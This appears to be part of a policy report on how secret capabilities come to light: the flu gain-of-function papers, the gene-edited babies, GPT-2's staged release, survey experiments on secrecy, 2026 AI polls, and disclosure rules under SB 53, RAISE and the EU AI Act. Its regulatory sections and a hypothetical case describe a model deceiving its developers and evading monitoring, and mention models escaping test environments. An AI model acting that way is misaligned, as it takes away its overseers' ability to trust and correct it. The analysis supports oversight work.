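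The people who learned of this capability early objected, because their job was to look for danger and they had a channel for reporting it. But they learned of it only after the experiments were over. Nobody had stopped the NIH from funding the work, and by then the choice was about who should read the results.

The government promised to give the missing details to researchers and health officials with a legitimate need for them, which raised the question of who would qualify. Ten days later the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that the research must not undermine a new international agreement for sharing flu viruses and the resulting benefits. Countries that had supplied samples could reasonably have asked why others should decide whether they could see the results.

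In January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to the most worrying experiments. The NIH (2012) praised them and said government agencies would observe the pause too. The pause lasted about a year.

The secrecy did not last as long. At the end of March the NSABB (2012) examined revised versions of both papers and voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's. It voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, subject to further scientific review. The board had heard more about how the results could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and the government had not found a practical way to share the details with only approved readers. The government agreed to full publication on 20 April (The Scientist), and both papers appeared by the end of June.

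The dispute had a more lasting effect on funding. A policy issued in March 2012 required federal agencies to check proposals for research on certain dangerous organisms before funding them. If the risks remained serious, an agency could classify the work, withdraw the money or ask the researchers to withhold results, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. In October 2014 the government paused funding for a broader group of experiments that might make flu and two related coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 under a new review system. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause while officials wrote stricter rules.

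### The gene-edited babies

The biophysicist He Jiankui, at a university in Shenzhen, edited human embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV. Twin girls from the experiment were born in October 2018. Scientists widely condemned the experiment as premature and medically unnecessary, because doctors could already safely prevent fathers with HIV from infecting their children at conception.

Ryan Ferrell, the experiment's publicist, listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what He Jiankui was doing. They included a Nobel laureate, business executives and at least one Chinese politician. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first gene-edited babies* (Cohen, 2019) traced what some of them had done.

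Several people had objected in private to He Jiankui's plan to create gene-edited babies. In January 2018 Matthew Porteus, a doctor at Stanford University, spent at least half an hour telling him why the plan was wrong, and assumed he had talked him out of it. Porteus did not know the trial had been under way for months. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, hoped a friendly relationship would slow He Jiankui down.

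Nobel laureate Craig Mello heard about the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello replied that the experiment put the child's health at risk, and added, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this." Gizmodo noted that he nevertheless remained a scientific adviser to one of He Jiankui's companies until the news broke.

Others were more encouraging or stayed out of it. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He Jiankui at Stanford, says he advised against the experiment, but his reply to the news of the pregnancy began, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" The consultant Steve Lombardi had ethical qualms but still looked for investors in a related business. Yu Jun, a prominent Chinese geneticist, was in the room while couples discussed the consent forms. He told Cohen he had been chatting about something else and that what was happening was none of his business.

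*Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) discusses the reasons some scientists gave for not speaking out. They said they had been unsure what He Jiankui intended or thought he had given up, they felt bound to respect a confidence, and they knew of no international body to tell. The last reason is partly convincing, since a doctor in California had no obvious authority to call about an experiment in Shenzhen. But these were senior scientists with tenure and access to journalists, so they would have risked much less by speaking out than a junior employee would. A warning in April 2018 would have come too late to prevent the twins' pregnancy, but it might have prevented the trial's second pregnancy, which was still at an early stage that November.

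All these accounts date from after the scandal, when everyone involved had a reason to say they had objected. John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, first said he barely knew He Jiankui, then admitted they had discussed opening a clinic together. Emails from the time are better evidence, but journalists have seen only some of them. A year after the births, American researchers and universities had given only partial accounts of their involvement, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019).

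He Jiankui had planned to announce the births himself alongside a scientific paper. But he had also entered the trial in a public Chinese registry, where a reporter found it. The news came out on 26 November 2018, China time, without any of the sixty people who knew needing to break a confidence.

The Chinese government ordered the team to stop work on 29 November 2018 (Associated Press, 2018). A court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and implanting an edited human embryo has been a crime in China since 2021. A WHO panel called for a registry of gene-editing research. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude et al., 2020) proposed a channel through which scientists could report such experiments abroad. He Jiankui did not register his experiment until November 2018, after the twins were born,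 so a registry would have helped only if researchers had to register experiments before starting them.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing paragraphs on almost any subject. It disclosed what the model could do but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one for spam, impersonation and fake news. This was the first prominent case of an AI developer announcing a model and withholding it on safety grounds.

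Many AI researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and thought that nobody could check its claims without the model. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the attempt at a careful release but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted", as MIT Technology Review reported. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, replied that the field would one day have to handle much more dangerous research and needed examples to learn from.

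OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. A language model's size is usually given in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The February version had 124 million parameters. The next two had 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, released in November, had 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps gave OpenAI and its partners time to study each version's risks and benefits before the next release.

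In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full GPT-2 model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version before it. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead with the release. Another group of partners showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

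This doesn't prove the critics right, because a successful precaution would also have prevented misuse. But two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model in August, so OpenAI's last few months of caution can't have protected anyone much. The company acknowledged that determined people could build such models without its help.

Staged release no longer necessarily ends with the public being able to download the full model, as it did with GPT-2. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers in 2020 and sold access to it, and did not release another language model for download until August 2025. When Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it did not promise to release the model's parameters to the public later. Delay gives outsiders less protection against a company's mistakes if they can never examine the model themselves.

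### What exposure changed

Exposure stopped the practice only in He Jiankui's case. His experiment had embarrassed the Chinese government, and no powerful institution wanted it to continue. The bird flu researchers paused their work and then resumed it, and the lasting change was to the funding rules. Fouchier and Kawaoka needed public money, so the government could influence them without keeping their results secret.

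The exposure of cell-site simulators changed the rules for using them more than it changed the practice. Federal agents needed warrants, and defence lawyers knew what to ask, but the police kept a tool they found useful. The outcome was similar for the NSA's telephone records, where Congress kept the capability but restricted its use.

Exposure did the least harm to Clearview's business with the police. The company lost most of its potential private customers in the United States and faced large fines in Europe, but its main customers were the authorities that might have restricted it. The publicity may even have helped by making more police departments aware of the product. GPT-2 was not a case of exposure, because OpenAI made the announcement itself. The criticism did not stop developers from withholding later models.

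In January 2020, The Hill reported that federal legislation on face recognition seemed likely. Congress was still debating what limits to set in September 2025, when US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $9.2 million contract with Clearview, according to Biometric Update.

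## Surveys and experiments on how people judge secrecy and disclosure

When the NSA's telephone records or Clearview's database became public, people learned of the capability, the secrecy and the consequences at almost the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the anger. Survey experiments can separate these effects. Researchers give randomly chosen groups nearly identical stories that differ in one detail, such as whether the government kept its action secret, and compare the answers. Most of the relevant experiments are about American foreign policy, and a few are about companies or about workers who use AI. Pollsters ask about AI companies, but rarely about secrecy.

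### Secrecy matters less than success

For *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick (2020) ran three experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults. Every participant read two short stories about a crisis abroad. In one, a dictator is torturing his people and rebels are trying to overthrow him. The US government helps the rebels and either informs the American public or keeps the operation "completely secret". Participants rated the government's actions from 1 (strong disapproval) to 7 (strong approval), then rated them again after learning whether the operation had worked.

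In the first experiment, secrecy lowered approval by 0.60 points when people didn't yet know the outcome. Once they knew it, secrecy lowered approval by only 0.16 points, while success raised it by 1.20. Adding up the effects Myrick reports gives the average rating for each combination.

| Experiment | Open success | Secret success | Open failure | Secret failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: basic version | 4.38 | 4.18 | 3.18 | 2.99 |
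| 2: some participants read that the public was opposed | 4.51 | 4.20 | 3.25 | 3.03 |
| 3: secrecy brought no advantage | 4.62 | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.92 |

In all three experiments, people preferred secret operations that succeeded over open ones that failed. Myrick concludes that Americans have only a weak preference for transparency and mostly judge a policy by its results.

The second experiment tested whether people judge secrecy more harshly when a government uses it to act against its own voters' wishes. Some participants read that more than 80 percent of the public opposed interfering. This lowered approval of open operations as well as secret ones, and secrecy did not significantly add to the drop.

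People objected more to secrecy when it served no purpose. In the third experiment, participants in the secret condition read that the government had kept the operation secret even though military experts had agreed that secrecy would not affect the outcome. The penalty for secrecy was 0.89 points before the outcome and 0.55 after it. These penalties were much larger than those in the first experiment, though the comparison is a little loose because different people took part in each.

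Asking for a second rating right after revealing the outcome may have made people focus on the outcome. Myrick therefore gave a fourth sample of 1,000 adults the whole story at once and asked for a single rating. The effect of secrecy was even smaller, and success mattered at least four times as much.

*Democratic Peace and Covert Military Force* (Carnegie, Kertzer and Yarhi-Milo, 2023) tested how people judge secret attacks on other democracies. Participants were more favourable to them than predicted by the theory, often assumed in political science, that governments hide such attacks because voters would be appalled. Even those who cared most about transparency weighed it against the practical benefits they expected from secrecy.

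If people judge AI companies in the same way, they would forgive a company for hiding a model that turned out to be useful. OpenAI's mathematics model might be an example. But people usually hear of a new AI system before anyone knows what it will lead to, so their reaction in the first weeks after a disclosure will probably be closer to the larger penalty found before the outcome was known.

There are also reasons to expect people to judge companies more harshly. In Myrick's stories, a government acts abroad in what it takes to be the national interest, and no American dies even if the operation fails. An AI company makes money from its secret, and survey respondents may be among the people it puts at risk. Unlike Clapper, the fictional government also had not denied anything beforehand.

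### The reason for the secrecy, and who breaks it

The public probably accepts some of the reasons companies give for withholding a model more readily than others. Myrick (2024), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, asked American adults about agreements that governments negotiate in private, and randomly varied the government's justification. People generally disliked the secrecy. They were more willing to accept it if the talks involved sensitive information or if secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less willing if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

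By analogy, an AI company could defend a delay as an "adaptation buffer" for security firms. It would have much more trouble defending a delay meant to stop the public from turning against it, one of the motives Kokotajlo predicts. The company would therefore do better to give the first reason even if the second was the real one. Participants in an experiment know the motive because the researcher tells them, but the public would have to guess.

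Governments can also reveal a secret without officially confirming it. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on what it calls quasi-secrecy, such as remarks by anonymous officials. These remarks can raise support for using military force, apparently because people take them as a sign that the policy is working. That fits Pozen's explanation of why governments tolerate leaks. Anonymous remarks about an AI company's internal model might not work as well, because a reader who distrusts the company could take them for advertising.

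Carson argues that official confirmation matters even when everybody already knows the truth. Researchers have tested this by describing an attack by an obvious culprit and varying whether the attacking government admits or denies it. *Denying the Obvious* found that denial had a significant effect on whether people in the attacked country wanted to escalate. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon found no significant difference.

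A denial might work by letting the victim's leaders save face, by being less insulting than an open admission, or by leaving some people unsure who was responsible. An AI company that declines to comment on a leaked model can hope to create similar doubt. It is less likely to benefit from face-saving, because a legislator who says nothing about a leaked model does not avert a war by staying silent.

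Secrecy may also make information seem better than it is. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. They also rated government documents as better quality when the documents were supposedly secret. In the disclosure models of Grossman and Milgrom, by contrast, outsiders assume the worst about anything they can't see. The situations differ, since a document marked "secret" plainly exists, while a silent company may have nothing to hide. But if people react to AI models as they did to those documents, a rumoured, unreleased model could seem better to them than a released one with the same abilities.

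### Owning up and getting caught

Lawyers and public relations advisers call it "stealing thunder" when a company announces its own bad news before somebody else does. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen tested this in 2005 with an experiment about a company in a crisis. Participants found the company more credible when it revealed the problem itself than when another party did. Those who found it more credible also tended to think the crisis was less serious.

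In 2012, An-Sofie Claeys and Verolien Cauberghe added a second variable, how an organisation responds once the news is out. An organisation that broke the news itself could simply give the facts, but one that waited for others to break it did better if it also tried to repair its reputation, for instance by apologising.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann seem to have found the opposite in 2025. In thirteen experiments, people had less trust in those who disclosed that they had used AI in their work. This held for a range of cases, including professors, analysts, artists and investment funds, and whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann attribute the lower trust to reduced legitimacy, meaning that people saw using AI as a less proper way to do the job.

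The two results differ mainly because the researchers compared honesty with different alternatives. In the 2005 experiment, participants heard the bad news either way, and only the person who told them changed. In most of the experiments on AI use, participants never learned about the AI use unless the user disclosed it. Schilke and Reimann's last experiment also tested exposure by a third party, which reduced trust more than voluntary disclosure did.

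A company's reputation therefore fares best if it keeps quiet and is never caught, second best if it owns up, and worst if it is exposed. Suppose a company loses 1 unit of trust by owning up and 3 by being exposed. Its expected loss from silence is then 3 times the probability of exposure, so owning up is better only if that probability is above one in three. These numbers are invented, but the calculation explains why a company could sincerely believe in the value of openness and still disclose only what it expects to leak.

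The probability of exposure rises as more people learn of an undisclosed model, and rises sharply if the model attacks someone. So a company might reasonably stay silent in the first month and disclose the model in the sixth. Its decision-makers may also care less about exposure if they expect to have left by then.

An undisclosed AI capability also differs from the crisis and the use of AI at work because it can be good news. Investors may reward a company for revealing a model with remarkable mathematical ability, but revealing that the same model can break into computer networks is closer to announcing a fault in a product. The stealing-thunder result seems most relevant to this second kind of news, particularly after an incident that other people are already investigating.

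None of these experiments varies whether an AI developer hid a capability. A direct test would be quite easy to design. Every participant would read about the same model. Some would read that the company had announced it within a month, others that the company had told only the government, and others that a newspaper had exposed it after nine months. The researchers would also vary whether the model had done any harm in the meantime, since Myrick's results suggest that people would otherwise imagine an outcome and respond to that.

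### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI in September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving unreleased models. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, conducted from 24 to 28 September. In the survey, 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

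In a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Of those polled, 39% trusted neither the Democrats nor the Republicans to handle AI well, and 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling it.

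Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers almost the same days. In it, 86% of respondents wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, and 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) explains that the question asked about support for the standards even if they slowed development, which makes the answer more informative than simple agreement that safety is good.

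In a Quinnipiac poll, 81% of adults said safety should come before innovation, though 69% also thought it important to keep up with China, according to 최's article *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* for the South Korean news agency Newspim. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

Quinnipiac's respondents sounded more eager to slow AI development than AP-NORC's. *استطلاع*, from the Egyptian news site Elbalad, reports that 30% of them wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until its safety could be assessed, 47% wanted to slow it down for that purpose, 14% wanted to keep the current pace and 5% wanted to speed up. In total, 77% wanted to slow or pause development, while 64% told AP-NORC in the same week that it was too fast. Opinion can hardly have moved 13 points in a day or two, but Quinnipiac's question, unlike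 AP-NORC's, gave respondents a good reason for slowing down.

CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most people worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing and 13% said it would be bad. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* adds that 69% had followed the news that AI companies themselves were calling for a slowdown, so the September answers were not purely a spontaneous reaction to the incidents.

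### Whether opinion had changed

Most Americans held similar views before the summer's incidents. In the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), based on a survey from 17 to 23 February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. The AP-NORC figure seven months later was one point higher.

The two questions aren't identical. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Overall, 63% of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly, or 75% of those who gave an opinion. The equivalent of that 75% in the AP-NORC poll was about 65%. The same two polls could therefore be used to argue that concern had been steady or that it had fallen, depending on whether the unsure respondents are counted.

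Other polls from before the summer show majorities at least as large. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll in May held that view. A year earlier, the Axios Harris poll asked whether companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, or move fast and risk mistakes. According to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77% chose the slower option and 23% the faster one.

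Comparisons are safer when one pollster repeats its own question. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since it began asking in March. Chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference, since the margin of error on the change is nearly four points if the August sample was about as large as September's.

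Quinnipiac found a larger change, with 72% opposing a new AI data centre in their area, up from 65% in March. The two polls had margins of error of 3.5 points, which gives a margin of about five points on the difference, so opposition probably grew. But the Newspim article links this to electricity prices and jobs, and people can object to a noisy data centre nearby without having any view on what the company using it has disclosed.

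In September, 74% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac had already described trust in AI as low in March, when seven in ten respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In May, 65% of respondents told CBS News that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the US, and 18% said it would increase the number. CBS News noted that a majority had expected a reduction throughout the previous year.

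The best test of whether the incidents changed minds would be a survey with the same questions before and after them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close. The center asked the same core questions of 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and of 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. With a third round in the autumn, researchers could compare opinions in September with those in early summer without differences in wording affecting the results.

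*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in the midterm elections told NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The poll asked about the two together, so it doesn't separate voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about rogue AI. It also doesn't show how these issues affected which candidates they chose.

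### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, so their survey answers may not apply elsewhere. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

British opinion on regulation looks more like American opinion. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, surveyed more than 3,500 UK residents in late 2024. They found that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in an earlier survey, and 88% thought it important that the government or a regulator could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The latter question was about products in use, so respondents may not have considered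 models that developers keep to themselves.

### What the polls leave out

A poll about the pace of AI can't show whether people tacitly accept undisclosed capabilities, because none of these questions established what respondents knew. A person who says AI is moving too fast may be thinking of the chatbot on her phone and not know that companies have stronger models they haven't released. If she found out, she might be more alarmed, or relieved that the companies hadn't released them.

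Questions about trust come closer to measuring how people judge secrecy, because a person who distrusts a company's leaders has reason to doubt what they say about their models. But people can distrust those leaders for other reasons. Respondents to YouGov's 13 November question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies* (2026), can base their answers on anything they have heard about those leaders, from layoffs to their politics.

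Myrick points out that polls about secrecy can mislead too. In a 2012 poll about stopping Iran from building a nuclear weapon, more Americans favoured open military action than covert action. Some may have objected not to secrecy itself but to covert action they thought was less likely to work or involved nastier methods. When Myrick's experiments held the outcome constant, most of the dislike of covert action disappeared. A poll that simply asked whether AI companies should keep powerful models secret would have the same problem, since many respondents would take "secret" to imply "dangerous".

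People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without writing to a legislator, changing their vote or cancelling a subscription. Their answers also don't reveal their threshold for joining a protest. Publishing the result can still have an effect, because it helps make the public's wish for safety standards common knowledge among legislators.

A more useful poll would first ask whether people think AI companies have more capable models than the ones they sell. It would then describe a specific case and ask whether the company should have told the government, the public or neither, and how soon. One group could read about a model that proves theorems and another about a model that breaks into computers. If both groups objected equally to a six-month delay in disclosure, they would be objecting to the secrecy, whereas an objection from only the second group would come mostly from fear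 of the model.

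## Laws, company policies and agreements: what must be disclosed, and to whom

Legislators have begun to decide whether an AI company must tell the government or the public about a model it has not released. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. All three give officials some information about unreleased models, but the public mostly has to wait until a model is released.

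### What each law requires

SB 53 puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the Act defines roughly as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model.

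A company covered by SB 53 may not lie about catastrophic risks from its models or about whether it follows its own framework, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Grossman assumed in his disclosure model that sellers can't lie, and SB 53 makes that assumption a little more realistic. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue.

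The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The company may set a "reasonable schedule" other than quarterly, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), although people usually call the summaries quarterly. Journalists can't get the summaries through a records request because the bill exempts them from the state's Public Records Act, along with incident reports and reports from employees, according to the bill's official digest, which CalMatters reproduces.

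An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publish their risk assessments of internal models. Amendments removed that requirement and cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) still state that public trust would benefit from more information about frontier AI capabilities. Legislators seem to have accepted the case for openness without applying it to internal models, which people know least about.

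Under California's Act, a company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights. The Act's text also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A theft of weights that hurts nobody therefore isn't reportable. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which isn't known to have injured anyone, would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer in this way.

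New York's law is nearly identical, but it gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. Large developers must also register with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years.

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A Code of Practice explains how a company can comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. Companies that sign send the EU's AI Office a general description of how they manage risk and, for each model they place on the market, a detailed Model Report with test results. They must also report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. The deadlines range from two days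 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who learns | How soon | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Release of a new frontier model | Everyone | By the release | Yes |
| SB 53 | A risk assessment of internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
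| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Only anonymised yearly totals, from 2027 |
| RAISE | Developing or operating a frontier model in New York | Department of Financial Services | Beforehand, then every two years | The filing doesn't describe internal models |
| RAISE | Release of a new frontier model | Everyone | By the release | Yes |
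| RAISE | A risk assessment of internal use | Department of Financial Services | Every three months | No |
| RAISE | A critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in danger | Not automatically |
| EU Act and Code | Placing a systemic-risk model on the market | AI Office | By market placement | At most a summary |
| EU Act and Code | A serious incident | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not automatically |

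### Models that never reach the market

These laws borrow heavily from product safety law, which assumes that a company first develops something and then sells it. Regulators can wait for the sale because customers complain about faults, reviewers test the product and competitors take it apart. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a January 2026 paper by two MIT researchers, argues that a model used only inside the company gets none of this outside scrutiny. There may also be no particular day when it changes from an experiment to a tool the company relies on.

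Both state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to somebody outside the company, so companies don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally. Separate provisions cover internal use. One requires a company to review its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. A company could maintain that it was still testing a model that several hundred of its engineers used every day.

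European law is harder to interpret because the Act treats AI models and the systems built from them differently. It covers a system once a company puts it into service "for own use", which seems to include internal use. It covers a general-purpose model only once the company places it on the market. But Recital 97, an explanatory passage that guides courts without binding them, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer puts a system containing it into service. A model that can run code on the company's servers is probably part of such a system. The paper therefore concludes that the Act covers most models that companies use for real internal work. The research exemption applies only to systems built and used solely for science, so speeding up the development of a commercial product shouldn't qualify.

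Recital 97 also contains an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that the obligations should always apply to models with systemic risk, so a frontier developer would have trouble relying on the exception.

A company must send the AI Office a Model Report only if it places the model on the market. For an internal model, according to the paper, the office would therefore probably receive mainly the general description of how the company manages risk. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's reading of Recital 97. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the Model Report should be due as well. Until the AI Office or a court settles the point, a company can reasonably argue for sending less.

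Internal models also change more often than products do. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, even though no single change was large. Under all three laws, the company largely decides which changes are big enough to report. A quarterly summary would eventually mention the model, but the company doesn't have to include the underlying test results, and neither state has a technical way to check the summary.

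A regulator's power to demand documents is of limited use here, because officials have to know which company to ask and what to ask for. New York's register identifies the companies, but it doesn't help officials work out what to ask for, because registered companies don't have to list their internal models.

Officials in other industries can see confidential work without publishing it. American nuclear inspectors are stationed at power plants, and drug companies submit their trial plans before they test a drug on people. The paper considers similar oversight for any AI model that does work its developer depends on or has access to sensitive infrastructure. That would target the right models, but officials would have to trust the company's description of what each one does. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it would catch a lot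 of harmless use and miss a dangerous model that a few people use sparingly.

The gap is narrower than it first looks, at least in the two American states, because officials there will receive summaries with some information about internal models. If those officials do nothing, their silence may be tacit acceptance. But voters won't see the summaries.

### One model, used internally for six months

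Suppose a large American company finishes training a model on 1 February 2027 and releases it on 1 August. Between those dates, its staff in San Francisco, New York and Dublin use the model to write software and run experiments. On 1 March the model deceives its developers and evades their monitoring, seriously enough to count as a critical safety incident in both California and New York, but it puts nobody in immediate danger.

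The company must report the incident to New York's regulator by 4 March and to California's by 16 March. If it summarizes its internal-use risk assessments every three months, it also sends both states a first summary by the beginning of May and another by the beginning of August. A company that persuaded California to accept a six-month schedule might send its first summary in the week of the release.

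The European Commission may know that the model exists before February. Companies must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which they can often predict before training ends. But the notification contains little about what the model can do. A Model Report is due in February if the use in Dublin counts as placing the model on the market, and in August if it doesn't. The argument for the February date would be much weaker if only the American offices had used the model. The March incident probably wouldn't be reported to the Commission, because evading a monitor does not in itself cause the kinds of harm that the Code counts as serious.

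The public gets its first report on the model on 1 August, six months after the company began using it and five months after the incident. If the company never releases the model, neither state law requires a public report on it. That may soon matter, because employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have said their companies might never release some of their next models.

Shorter periods of internal use can also fall between the state summaries. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, somewhat longer than the month Shlegeris gave. Quarterly summaries are about 13 weeks apart, so if a six-week period starts at a random time, the chance that a summary falls due during it is 6/13, or about 46%. Unless something went wrong, the state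 would therefore more likely than not learn about such a model from the company's public announcement.

### Employees who report risks

An employee is often the only person who can tell a regulator that a summary is misleading. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have good reason to think that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company is violating SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

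This protection is narrow. Amendments to the bill removed contractors, and the Act doesn't protect engineers who train models but have no safety duties, or safety researchers who go to a newspaper. General whistleblower laws cover more people, but they mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, and keeping a powerful model in-house is usually legal. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own. The EU's general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

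From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports that protected employees make. The figures may help show whether employees had kept quiet because they had no safe way to object, though a small number of reports could also mean that the employees with concerns don't qualify for protection.

### What a listed company must tell investors

Anthropic's shares now trade on the stock market, so the company must also follow federal securities law. The test there is whether a fact is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. How dangerous a model is matters only indirectly. An internal model far ahead of anything on sale could easily be material.

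A company doesn't have to disclose every material fact. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that silence is misleading only if the company had a duty to speak. Listed companies must describe their main risks and known business trends in annual and quarterly reports. They must also announce certain events within four business days, including a cyberattack once they have judged it material. No rule requires them to announce that they have trained a powerful model. The cyberattack rule covers damage to a company's own systems and data, so it could apply if someone stole Anthropic's model weights, but it might well not apply if one of Anthropic's models broke into somebody else's computers.

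Half-truths carry more legal risk than silence. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over filings that described a security failure as only a possibility after Google had already found one. An AI company that warns investors its models "could" escape from a test environment might face a similar claim if one already has.

Another rule, Regulation FD, generally forbids a listed company to give material information to favoured investors or analysts without telling everyone. This should stop a company from privately showing its largest shareholders an impressive unreleased model while appearing unremarkable to everyone else, which a developer that feared regulation might want to do. The company can still legally brief government officials and share the information with business partners, such as testers, who promise to keep it confidential.

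The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An Anthropic engineer with no safety role could rely on it if an undisclosed model had made the company's filings misleading, but not merely because the model was dangerous.

### What companies promise

Companies have also made their own commitments. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the part of the first report on automated AI research. Its *Featured Research* page dates the review to 8 May.

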